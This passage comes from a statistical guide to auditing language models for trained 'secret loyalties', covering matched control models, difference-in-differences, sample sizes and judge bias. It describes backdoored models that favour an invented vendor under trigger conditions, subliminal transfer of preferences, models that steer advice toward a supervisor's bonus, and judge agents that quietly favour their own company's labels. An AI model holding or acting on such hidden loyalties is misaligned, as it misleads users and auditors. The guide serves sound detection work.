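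For the invented suppliers, the first kind of control model would be trained on purchasing data without any examples that recommend Arden. The second would be trained with those recommendations included, but with a random supplier named in each. Subtracting the first leaves both any preference for Arden and the effect of learning to recommend suppliers at all. Subtracting the second removes most of that general effect, so what remains is closer to the preference for Arden alone.

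The controls that developers release vary in how closely they match the loyal models. xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* pairs each loyal model with a control that had an "identical recipe, no loyalty installed". In 2vane's *LoyalLens*, the training data for the loyal and control models differ by only about 120 answer tokens.

A result from Amjith and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on the reference. They asked models which animal they loved and counted the answers that named a cat:

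| Model | Answers naming a cat |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8% |
| Student of a teacher told to love cats | 42% |
| Student of a teacher told to hate cats | 39% |

Subtracting the starting checkpoint gives a gain of 34 points for cats, but subtracting the students of the cat-hating teacher leaves only 3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the output of a teacher preoccupied with cats, whether it loved or hated them. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for crimson, which 65% of answers named as a favourite colour after training with a teacher that loved it and 3% with one that hated it.

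The starting checkpoint is still needed when there is a matched control, because a gap between the suspect model and the control could mean that the suspect gained a preference or that the control lost one. *Assert, don't describe* therefore compares pairs of fine-tuned models with each other and with the untuned model. An auditor testing for favouritism would likewise report scores for the suspect model, the control and the starting checkpoint.

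### A control fine-tune in practice

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on GPT-4.1 nano. They used a system prompt to instruct a teacher copy of the model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. After filtering out unfaithful paraphrases and words associated with the animal, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned a control model the same way on paraphrases from a teacher without a system prompt. They then asked each model 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question.

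| Teacher's animal | Gain over the control, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 |

A second experiment used sentences that insulted the animal, such as claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The control was also needed here because training on thousands of sentences about dolphins might make any model mention dolphins more often. The untuned model named the dolphin in 31.8% of answers and the control in 34.4%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.127). The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named it in about 52.5%, which is 18.1 points above the control.

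Subtracting the untuned model would have given a gain of 20.7 points, which is the 18.1 plus the control's own gain of 2.6 points. For eagles, the gain would have been 12.3 points against the untuned model and 12.8 against the control. The choice of reference therefore made little difference in this experiment, but Gisler and colleagues had to train the controls to find that out.

The p-values are of limited use for loyalty tests because Gisler and colleagues calculated them from differences between questions, with one fine-tuned model per condition. Small p-values show that this particular student differs from this particular control across the questions, but not how much two controls trained with different random seeds would differ from each other.

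Researchers also disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model that had only been pretrained. For each student of a biased teacher, they trained a control with the same settings on numbers from the unbiased model. Longer training made both kinds of student worse at predicting ordinary text, but only the students of biased teachers acquired the preference, so the control separated the general damage from the transferred trait.

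### What an outside auditor can do without the base model

An auditor outside the company often has no access to the starting checkpoint. If the company began with an openly released model and discloses the exact version, the auditor can download it. Otherwise, the company or a trusted third party could run the auditor's prompts on the checkpoint and return the answers without releasing the weights. The auditor would then have to trust whoever ran the prompts to use the right checkpoint and settings.

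Gisler and colleagues trained all their models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need the weights. If the audited model's base model is available through such a service, an auditor can train a control on ordinary examples of the task. How well the control matches will depend on how accurately the auditor guesses what was in the original training data.

An earlier version of the product is a weaker substitute, because an update may change many things besides the suspected training. Another model with the same pretraining is also a weaker substitute, because later training can change how strongly a model reacts to names. Khan, Amani and colleagues found this for two models built on Llama.

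Many companies also hide token probabilities. The auditor can then get usable log-odds from a few hundred sampled answers, using templates on which both models choose Arden between about 20% and 80% of the time in each order. Templates can be brought into this range, for example, by adjusting the suppliers' prices. If no reference model is available, the auditor can still report that the model favours Arden over comparable suppliers, but can't attribute this to fine-tuning.

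### The Quillory control

*One-Sided Gates*, a 2026 hackathon entry by Georg and Jonas (no surnames given) that has not been peer reviewed, shows why a matched control can be necessary and how it can mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend software for monitoring computer systems. They invented six vendors, Quillory, Sablewick, Harrowfen, Ostrel, Verrow and Calderwick, and trained some models to favour Quillory. The matched control, which bookxd documents in *c0_matched*, was trained on 1,376 conversations that did not favour any vendor.

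Because all the vendors are invented, the paper assumes that a model without loyalty would choose Quillory one time in six, or 16.7%. The control chose it on 17.2% of the test prompts. This is close to the expected rate, but with only 59 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. Invented names can also differ in appeal, which is a reason to measure the rate instead of assuming it.

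Two of the loyal models, both documented by bookxd, chose Quillory far more often on the same prompts. The model in *r2_data* chose it 79.7% of the time, and the one in *r2_rep* chose it 59.3% of the time. Subtracting the control gives 62.5 and 42.1 percentage points, or about 2.9 and 1.9 in log-odds.

The authors had meant these models to favour Quillory only when the user worked in a regulated industry, such as banking. To test this condition, they changed one detail in each prompt and recorded how far Quillory's share moved, in percentage points:

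| Detail added to the prompt | Control | r2_data | r2_rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated industry | -3.4 | -37.3 | -13.6 |
| Regulated industry used in training | -1.7 | -1.7 | +16.9 |
| Regulated industry not used in training | +5.2 | -5.2 | +8.5 |
| Meaningless identifier | +3.5 | 0.0 | -13.6 |
| Trigger belonging to a different model | +1.8 | +1.7 | +3.4 |

Only the changes of -37.3 and +16.9 points are statistically significant. The details had no statistically significant effect on this control.

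Adding a single clause that hinted at a property one vendor advertised raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 points (with a margin of 2.3) on a model without any loyalty, more than any change in the table. A vendor that matches what the user asks for should gain, so the rise shows that the model was using information about the vendors.

The authors subtract the matched control instead of the untuned base model because the base model wasn't trained on the six vendors or what they offer, so the clause can't move it towards the right one. If the clause raises a vendor's share by 41.5 points in a fine-tuned model and has no effect in the base model, subtracting the base model leaves the whole 41.5 points, which an auditor could mistake for loyalty. The matched control responds to the clause in the same way as the fine-tuned model, so subtracting it removes the increase.

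The problem also applies to real companies. If the hypothetical fine-tuned model learned from the purchasing data that Arden delivers fastest, it would have a legitimate reason to favour Arden in a template about an urgent order. The base model wasn't trained on that fact, so a control would need to learn it without also learning to favour Arden.

The Quillory control was trained for 232 steps and the two loyal models for 1,157 each, so the difference may include some effects of longer training. A penalty for moving away from the base model on ordinary requests limited such effects. On the paper's measure of this drift, the control scored 0.088, r2_data 0.080 and r2_rep 0.105, against 0.845 for a similar model trained without the penalty. The longer training therefore doesn't seem to have changed the models' general behaviour much more than the shorter training did. A control trained for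 1,157 steps would have settled whether the extra training contributed to the difference.

The control was also trained with three random seeds. One of the resulting models showed a statistically significant dependence on the condition, even though none had learned a loyalty. Multiple testing could explain this. If the five comparisons in the table were run on all three models, and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 54%.

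Training may also have given that one model a real but accidental dependence on the condition. More prompts wouldn't reveal this, but training more controls would show how often it happens. The paper concludes that one seed is not enough for a measurement. It also recommends reporting the shares of all six vendors, because Quillory's share could be normal even if the model had a strong accidental preference for another vendor.

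A single control can distort many comparisons at once. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 100 student models, each taught by a teacher that favoured two named colours, with one shared control. For 21 students, both colours scored lower than they did in the control. With only one control, it is unclear whether training lowered those preferences or the control happened to rate the colours highly.

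Tang, Anand and Paulo used a stricter comparison, in which a run passed only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed. An auditor usually has only one suspect model and can't retrain it, but can train several controls and check whether the suspect falls outside their range. As with control names, the more controls there are, the less likely a suspect without any loyalty is to score highest by chance.

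## How do the three controls combine into one estimate?

After counterbalancing and base-model adjustment, the invented fine-tuned model still favours Arden over Brook by 0.8 in log-odds more than its base model does. With only one competitor in the comparison, the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning raised Arden's standing or lowered Brook's. The auditor therefore puts other suppliers in Arden's place and repeats the whole comparison.

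The complete design crosses every condition with every other. The auditor writes several templates, fills each with the principal and with every control entity in turn, lists the options in both orders, and gives every prompt to both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. With 50 templates, one principal, 19 controls, two orders and two models, this takes 4,000 runs before any repetition. Leaving out part of the crossing can reintroduce a bias that the design is meant to remove. If the auditor showed Arden in both orders but always listed the controls first, position bias would raise the controls' scores and make Arden look less favoured.

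The auditor can cross other settings in the same way, and reasoning is one worth crossing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. The questions tested whether the model would decline chances to expand its own resources. The harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30.4 points when the same weights were tested with reasoning off.

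### Subtracting twice

The combined estimate is a difference-in-differences:

estimate = (principal in fine-tuned model - principal in reference model) - (control in fine-tuned model - control in reference model)

Each of the four scores is an average over both orders and all templates, preferably in log-odds. The change in the control's score measures how training affected a comparable name. Subtracting it from the change in the principal's score leaves the effect of training that is specific to the principal.

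Suppose that the auditor adds a third invented supplier, Cole, and has both models choose between Cole and Brook.

| Invented comparison | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden over Brook | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Cole over Brook | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Arden's specific gain is 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2. Cole, which nobody suspected the model of favouring, gained three quarters as much as Arden, so most of the apparent loyalty to Arden was probably a new bias against Brook. If the purchasing data contained complaints about Brook's deliveries, for example, every other supplier would gain against Brook.

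The auditor can also use the bottom row to predict how the model will choose between Arden and Cole. If preferences add up in log-odds, the model should favour Arden over Cole by 0.4 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards. If the result is clearly different, Arden's advantage depends on the competitor and no single number describes it.

### The same estimate as a regression

A logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an answer as a sum of terms, can estimate all these quantities together. For the invented suppliers, the equation is:

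log-odds of choosing the target over Brook = 0.1 + 0.4P + 0.6F + 0.2(P × F) + 0.4s + 0.6(s × F)

P is 1 when the target is Arden and 0 when it is Cole. F is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. As before, s is +1 when the target comes first and -1 when it comes second.

| Term | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | The base model's preference for Cole over Brook |
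| P | 0.4 | How much more the base model favours Arden than Cole |
| F | 0.6 | The change that fine-tuning made for Cole |
| P × F | 0.2 | The additional change for Arden |
| s | 0.4 | The base model's position effect |
| s × F | 0.6 | The change that fine-tuning made to the position effect |

The interaction term P × F represents targeted loyalty, and its coefficient is the difference-in-differences. For the fine-tuned model with Arden first, all six values add up to 2.3, which is the original 91% expressed as log-odds. Without the s × F term, the regression would fit the same position bias to both models, which could distort the other coefficients if their biases differ.

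When a test uses several templates, each needs its own starting level, because some wordings favour a supplier more than others. Analysts often use a mixed-effects model, which treats the templates as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this kind of model to choices between pairs of names. The language model tested had an extreme bias towards the name listed first, so the researchers estimated how demographic attributes changed the chance that it picked the second.

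### Who moved?

A forced choice measures only relative preference. The answer depends on the difference between two suppliers' strengths, so adding the same amount to every supplier's strength changes nothing. At least three invented histories fit the Arden, Brook and Cole results equally well. The numbers show how fine-tuning changed each supplier's strength:

| Invented history | Arden | Cole | Brook |
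|---|---|---|---|
| Brook lost most | +0.2 | 0 | -0.6 |
| Arden and Cole gained | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Brook and, slightly, Cole lost | 0 | -0.2 | -0.8 |

Testing more suppliers can make one explanation more plausible. If ten others also gained about 0.6 against Brook, Brook would be the exception. If none of them gained anything against Brook, Arden and Cole would be the exceptions, and the auditor should ask what the two have in common. Asking about one supplier at a time, as in the renewal question, gives each a separate score. But fine-tuning may also have changed how readily the model says "yes" in general, so the auditor still has to compare several suppliers to separate that change from a change specific to one supplier.

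If training favoured both Arden and Cole, Cole is a contaminated control. The auditor then subtracts part of the loyalty and gets an estimate of 0.2, although training added 0.8 for Arden. Economists face the same problem when a policy in one region affects its neighbours. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows algebraically that the method subtracts any effect of the policy on the control regions. An effect with the same sign as the one under study therefore pushes the estimate towards zero. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) found the same bias in a simple comparison of two groups.

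When Lamerton and Roger trained a loyalty without negative examples, it spread to politicians who resembled the principal. The closest matches to the principal would therefore have been the most contaminated controls.

Contamination can also exaggerate a loyalty if training lowers the scores of the control names. Lamerton and Roger's negative examples, for instance, included conversations in which the model refused to support politicians similar to the principal. If a company trained a model to recommend Arden and criticise its competitors, and an auditor used those competitors as controls, their scores would fall while Arden's rose, and the difference-in-differences would add the two changes together. An auditor should therefore report the change for each name beside the combined estimate.

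### The assumption that remains

The estimate measures targeted loyalty only if the model's treatment of the principal and the control would have changed equally without that loyalty. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe it directly, because the suspect model never went through the same training without the loyalty. A matched control model approximates that missing case, so using one as the reference model makes the assumption easier to defend.

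*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on neutral data shifted models' preferences for particular entities, although much less than fine-tuning on biased data did. Its researchers counted changes below a set threshold as no change. A threshold keeps small fluctuations from looking important, but an auditor looking for a weak loyalty needs to know how much the changes from neutral training usually differ between entities.

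The easiest way to check the parallel-trends assumption is to use several controls. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025), a paper on economic methods, distinguishes between assuming that the treated unit would have moved in parallel with each control separately and assuming it only for the controls as a pooled group. If the assumption holds for each control, all the controls should change by about the same amount. But suppose the changes for 19 invented suppliers ranged from 0.3 below their average to 0.3 above it. Arden's gain of 0.2 over Cole would then be unremarkable, even if the auditor had measured it exactly.

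If the company saved copies of the model before the suspected stage of training, the auditor can check whether Arden and the controls changed in parallel between those copies. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the economic literature, recommends plotting such earlier periods, stating how large a violation the check could have detected, and showing how much the conclusion depends on the assumption of parallel changes. For example, suppose the gap between Arden and the invented controls changed by up to 0.15 between earlier checkpoints. If a change of that size could have happened again, Arden's specific gain lies between 0.05 and 0.35, before allowing for sampling noise. If the change could have been twice as large, the range is -0.1 to 0.5, which includes zero. Parallel changes in earlier stages are only weak evidence about the suspected stage, because those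 stages may have used very different data.

The auditor can also ask about unrelated topics, where a loyalty should make no difference, such as which supplier's name is easier to spell. If Arden gains 0.2 there too, fine-tuning has probably strengthened the model's preference for the name itself. Subtracting this gain from the one on purchasing questions gives a triple difference. This method fails if the loyalty also affects the unrelated questions, because the auditor then subtracts part of the loyalty again. *Three's a crowd* (2026) finds that the bias in triple differences grows as spillover reaches more of the controls. Its proposed correction requires some controls that the spillover did not reach, so an auditor would probably need control questions far from purchasing as well as close to it.

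The assumption also depends on the choice of scale, because equal changes in log-odds are usually unequal in percentage points. When the changes are calculated from averaged percentages, Arden's is 12 points and Cole's is 11, which leaves a specific gain of about 1 point.

### How many answers the estimate needs

Suppose that each of the four cells (principal or control, fine-tuned or reference model) contains n independent answers, with rates near 50%. The variance of one cell's rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n. Variances add even when the auditor subtracts the rates, so the variance of the difference-in-differences is 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, and its standard error is:

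standard error ≈ 1/√n

The combined estimate has twice the standard error of a single rate, so it needs four times as many answers per cell for the same precision.

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect 80% of the time when the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 2.8/√n equal to 0.05 gives n = (2.8/0.05)², or about 3,100 answers per cell and 12,500 in total.

| Difference-in-differences to detect | Answers per cell | Total answers |
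|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 200 | about 800 |
| 10 points | about 780 | about 3,100 |
| 5 points | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |

Near 50%, Arden's gain of 0.2 in log-odds would raise its rate by 5 percentage points. The invented suppliers' rates are further from 50%, where log-odds are harder to estimate, so detecting the gain would take about 4,400 answers per cell, half in each order. A pilot with 100 answers per cell would have almost no chance of detecting it.

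The auditor can check the calculation with a null test, which puts two independent sets of answers from the same model through the full analysis. The true difference is zero, so the 95% interval should exclude zero in about 5% of such tests. Kaplan ran this test on 40 model configurations, and the interval excluded zero in two of them, the expected number. A much higher rate would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

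### Pairing answers to the same prompt

Giving every model the same prompts lets the auditor compare answers prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. Some templates favour Arden in both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each template removes that shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

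When each model gives one yes-or-no answer per prompt, analysts can use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the models differ. Suppose the invented models give different answers on 14 of 100 prompts, with 12 switching from Brook to Arden and 2 from Arden to Brook. If fine-tuning had no effect on the preference, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. Fourteen coin tosses split 12-2 or more unevenly 1.3% of the time, so p = 0.013.

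bookxd used the exact version of this test for the Quillory control. Naming an unregulated industry in the prompt lowered Quillory's share by 3.4 points, with a p-value of 0.69. That corresponds to six changed answers, four away from Quillory and two towards it, which is entirely compatible with chance.

McNemar's test applies to a single difference. For a difference-in-differences, the auditor can calculate the full estimate on each template, then find the mean and standard error of those values. This accounts for pairing and treats the template as the unit of evidence.

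### Why a thousand answers to one template are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Repeated answers to one template show how the model responds to that wording. They can't show whether the same result would appear with another wording. If an auditor uses T templates and collects K answers to each in every cell, the variance of the estimate, with rates near 50%, is about:

variance = (variance between templates + 1/K) / T

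Increasing K reduces only the second term. Suppose that Arden's true specific gain varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 templates and 157 answers to each, the auditor has 3,140 answers per cell, the standard error is 2.9 points, and the smallest detectable gain is 8 points. Ignoring the variation between templates would give 1.8 and 5 points instead. Even unlimited answers to the same 20 templates would lower the smallest detectable gain only to 6.3 points. With 100 templates, 46 answers to each would be enough to detect a gain of 5 points.

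Ignoring this grouping can make error bars much too small. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was three times larger after allowing for the grouping. Kaplan asked most questions in six paraphrased versions but counted each set of paraphrases as one unit. Kaplan calculates that a test needs four times as many distinct questions to halve the smallest change it can detect.

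A mixed-effects regression can also account for the grouping. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) says it generalises Miller's formulas, but warns that a simple version assumes the same amount of similarity within every group. The paper suggests comparing the two methods on the same data. For a loyalty test, the regression should let both the starting level and the P × F term vary between templates. If only the starting level varies, the regression allows some templates to favour Arden more than others but assumes that training added the same amount in all of them. This makes the interval for targeted loyalty too narrow.

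### Training runs as a separate level

More templates make the estimate for one fine-tuned model more precise, but they don't measure how much the result would change if the company repeated the training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. An auditor needs to know how much results vary between such runs to attribute a change to the suspected examples rather than to chance.

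*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows the danger of ignoring variation between training runs. Its developers fine-tuned a model on training sets of four sizes, and one of the increases in size gave a statistically significant improvement. However, the confidence interval covered only the choice of test items. When they retrained at every size with three new seeds, the average results for the four sizes differed by one item in a test of 1,000, compared with 14 items in the original runs.

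In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error that researchers usually report. Kaplan found much better agreement between runs. Two runs on entirely harmful advice lowered the share of acceptable answers by 12.1 and 12.4 points relative to the model trained on correct advice. Two runs are too few to estimate the variation well, though, and a 12-point effect can be easier to reproduce than a weak one. One of the three Quillory controls, after all, showed a significant effect even though it had learned no loyalty.

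When the suspect is a single commercial model, the auditor can train several matched controls and calculate Arden's difference-in-differences for each. Suppose five controls give an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the results follow a normal distribution, a new run without any loyalty would fall within about 0.46 of zero 95% of the time, and Arden's 0.2 is well inside that range. The range is wide partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so training more controls would usually narrow it.

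### Ranking the principal among the controls

An auditor who can't train new models can still use the control entities as a yardstick. The auditor calculates the shift from reference to fine-tuned model for the principal and for each of k controls, then counts the controls whose shift is at least as large as the principal's:

p = (1 + number of controls with a shift at least as large) / (k + 1)

With k controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), which is 5% for 19 controls. Like the earlier ranking of scores, the test assumes that if there is no loyalty, every name is equally likely to rank first. The test works even when every supplier is compared with Brook, because any change in Brook's standing adds the same amount to all the shifts and so doesn't change their ranking.

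Lamerton and Roger's static audit compared the principal with only four alternative politicians, so the principal's first place gives a p-value of 0.2. Pooling the alternatives gave about 0.03, but that test accounts only for random variation in the answers. The ranking also accounts for differences between politicians that are unrelated to loyalty, and four alternatives are too few to show much about how large those differences are.

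### Scanning for an unknown principal

Auditors often don't know which companies a model might favour, so they test a long list. If 100 companies have no special effect on the model and each is tested at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 7,500 answers per cell instead of 3,100.

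Holm's method gives the same protection and can find more real effects. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the companies flagged, which suits a scan that only selects candidates for closer study. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report. An auditor should likewise count every name tested, including those dropped after a quick look.

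Ranking the companies can't replace these corrections in a scan, because one of the 100 will always come first. Retesting the top company on new templates would show whether its shift is real, but harmless fine-tuning could also have produced a real shift for some company. The auditor can make a better comparison by finding the largest shift for any company in each matched control model and checking whether the suspect model's largest shift exceeds them all. With 19 controls, a suspect without a loyalty would exceed them all 5% of the time.

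### A worked case: loyalty from a reporting line

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) used a difference-in-differences design to test whether models give advice that benefits their supervisor. They did not fine-tune any models. The loyalty they studied came from two sentences in the system prompt telling the model that it reported to a fictional company's CEO, its board, or an external audit firm. The study therefore shows how the method works but is not evidence of trained loyalty.

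Each of eight models read that the CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, projected income exceeded this target by $40,000, and in the other half it fell short by $30,000. The model then recommended how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting either one would raise operating income enough to secure the bonus. For each recommendation, So and Imas assigned a score from 0 (fund it fully) to 1 (cut it entirely), and they measured how much a projected miss increased the cuts.

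| The model reports to | Increase in cuts when the bonus is at risk |
|---|---|
| CEO | 8.1 points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| External auditor | 4.3 points |

Even a model advising an auditor recommended larger cuts when income fell short, which might be ordinary caution. Subtracting that response leaves 8.1 - 4.3 = 3.8 points attributable to reporting to the CEO. The reporting line corresponds to fine-tuning in a loyalty audit, and the auditor condition is the reference. This assumes that, without loyalty, a shortfall would affect the advice equally whoever receives it.

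The evidence for the 3.8 points is weak. The 95% interval runs from -1.1 to 8.6, and the p-value is 0.065 one-sided and 0.129 two-sided. The standard error is therefore about 2.5 points, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. A true effect of 3.8 points would reach significance in a two-sided test about a third of the time. Comparing the CEO with the board and auditor combined gave 4.2 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.055. So and Imas did not correct for multiple tests. They also resampled individual trials, although the roughly 640 trials in each cell came from only two investment scenarios and eight models. The result therefore applies to those scenarios and models, which So and Imas chose after pilot tests to include more and less responsive ones.

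In a placebo test, the decision concerned equipment whose cost would not affect operating income. As expected, a projected miss had no detectable effect under any reporting line.

Because the document about the bonus always came first in the main study, So and Imas reran the CEO condition with the order reversed. The projected miss raised the cuts by 12.0 points in the new order and 11.5 in the original one (p = 0.883), so document order is unlikely to explain the CEO result. But the rerun had 960 trials on six models and left out the auditor condition, so it did not test the difference-in-differences.

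A follow-up experiment shows why the change in each condition matters. When the models were told the long-term cost of cutting the research programme, the difference-in-differences rose to 7.8 points. A projected miss raised the cuts by only 0.9 points in the CEO condition but lowered them by 6.9 in the auditor condition. Most of the estimate therefore came from the comparison side, as with the invented aversion to Brook. The 7.8 figure excludes DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas dropped after seeing its unusual results. Including it gives 4.2 points.

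Their strongest evidence comes from changing only who would receive the bonus. With the model always reporting to the CEO, a projected miss raised the cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the CEO and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. The gap of 8.0 points has a 90% interval of 2.6 to 13.4 and was positive in all four models that were still available. General caution about a shortfall and the reporting line can't explain the gap, because both were the same in the two versions. However, the cuts rose by 13.6 points when the income target served the company's public earnings forecast instead of anyone's bonus, so the models responded to a company-wide goal about as strongly as to their supervisor's pay.

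## What can still be mistaken for loyalty after these controls?

The combined estimate cancels any influence that affects the principal and the control entities equally, but a template that suits one name, or a scoring method that treats one name's answers differently, can still distort it. Even a model with a real, trained preference for a principal may not act on that principal's behalf.

### Templates that suit one name

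Suppose again that the invented fine-tuned model has learned that Arden delivers fastest. Two of ten templates mention an urgent order. Arden's difference-in-differences is 1.0 in log-odds on those two and 0 on the other eight. The average of 0.2 looks like a small general preference, but it comes entirely from what the model learned about delivery speed. Such effects can be large. In the Quillory experiments, a single clause produced a 41.5-point rise.

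Reporting the estimate for each template separately exposes the problem. The auditor can also use neutral paraphrases, which reword the question without giving a reason to prefer either name. *Mind the Gap* used five such templates to ask about pairs of values. One asked which value should take priority when the two are in tension, and another asked which response is preferable when the values clash. Averaging over the templates reduces the influence of any single phrase. But paraphrases can share an assumption. For example, five versions of a question about an urgent order would all give the model a reason to choose the fastest supplier. The templates therefore need to cover different situations as well as different wordings.

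Held-out templates guard against another error, choosing wordings because they gave striking results. The auditor sets these templates aside and runs them only after fixing the principal, the controls and the scoring rule. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which principal is suspected writes them. If the invented auditor's held-out set contains no urgent orders, Arden's gain will disappear. The auditor will still need a matched control to tell whether the model learned a fact about delivery or a loyalty that appears only in urgent orders.

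Even the verb in a prompt may affect the answer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) has 102 models name, choose or recommend one brand in each of 42 categories, from soft drinks to cloud providers. Each model answers eight times per category and verb. One measure is how often a model's answers match its most common answer to the "name" question. The study also calculates this for the "name" question itself, because random sampling can change a model's answer even when the wording stays the same. An audit that compares wordings needs the same baseline.

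### Forced choices and free answers

A preference in a forced choice may not appear in free-text answers, though the evidence is mixed. According to the review in *GYROval*, Kabir and colleagues found that models' cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. In a spot check for another benchmark, CDEval, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 stated no preference for either side.

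*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, measured bias from the probabilities of the answer letters. Some of these scores could have reflected only how a model begins its answers. GLM, for example, starts with a new line, and Yi starts with a long preamble. The study tested this by having seven models explain their reasoning in one or two sentences before answering (A) or (B), with 60 answers per model. In six of the seven, the log-odds after reasoning leaned the same way as in the original forced choice. The exception, Baichuan, was close to neutral in both formats. This is good evidence that the direction of the bias did not come from how the answers began. It is weaker evidence about free answers in general, because every response still had to end with one of two letters.

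In another study, *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), the question format completely changed the result. Chupilkin tested whether three models agreed that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike and discrimination "can sometimes be justified". He asked for a yes or no, then for a rating from 0 to 100, and also ran a list experiment, a method social scientists use for sensitive questions. The model sees four factual statements, two true and two false, and reports only how many it agrees with. In half the runs, the list also contains one sensitive statement, and the average increase in the count estimates how often the model agrees with it. Each version of the list had 100 runs per model.

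| Model | Answered yes to | Average rating above 50 for | Positive effect in the list experiment for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | None | All four |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance | All four |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

Chupilkin interprets the extra agreement from Sonnet and Gemini as approval that direct questions suppress, but the list format could also explain the result. "Can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim, and a model that reads it among facts about dolphins and the Earth's orbit may judge whether it is literally true rather than whether to endorse the practice. The list experiment alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

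An auditor should therefore repeat part of the test with free answers. If the invented model favours Arden only when it has to pick a name, the auditor can report a preference in forced choices but shouldn't assume that it affects the advice users receive. Free answers are closer to ordinary use, but a person or a program has to score them.

### When the judge creates the effect

Auditors often use a second language model to judge whether an answer favours the company it describes, and this judge's errors can be mistaken for loyalty. Suppose the base and fine-tuned models each answer questions about two suppliers, Arden and Cole, and none of the answers shows favouritism. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the answers in three of the four combinations of model and supplier. It flags 25% of the fine-tuned model's answers about Arden, which are warmer and more detailed because that model's training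 data contained more information about Arden. The difference-in-differences is (25 - 5) - (5 - 5) = 20 percentage points, all of it from the judge's errors.

A judge that has the same error rates in every cell can't create an effect, but it shrinks a real one. If it flags 90% of biased answers and 25% of neutral ones, a true gap of 20 points appears as (0.90 - 0.25) × 20 = 13 points.

Names can cause unequal errors. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a file with four answers to each question and had them select the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote every answer, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent, Codex,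 favoured GPT-4o over Opus 3 on general questions but not on proofs.

Both agents also preferred answers attributed to more capable models, which could be a shortcut for judging quality. But their preferences between Opus 3 and GPT-4o did not match their own ratings of the two models' capabilities, so Betley and colleagues suspect some bias towards each agent's own company. The agents never gave the labels as a reason in the text they wrote for the user, so an auditor can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal the labels' influence.

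Hiding the labels worked better than asking for fairness. With instructions to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. With instructions to load only the questions and answers, it disappeared in both. A loyalty auditor can also hide labels by replacing every company's name with one placeholder before the judge sees the text, and by hiding which model wrote it. Scoring the answers again with the names visible shows how much the names affect the judge.

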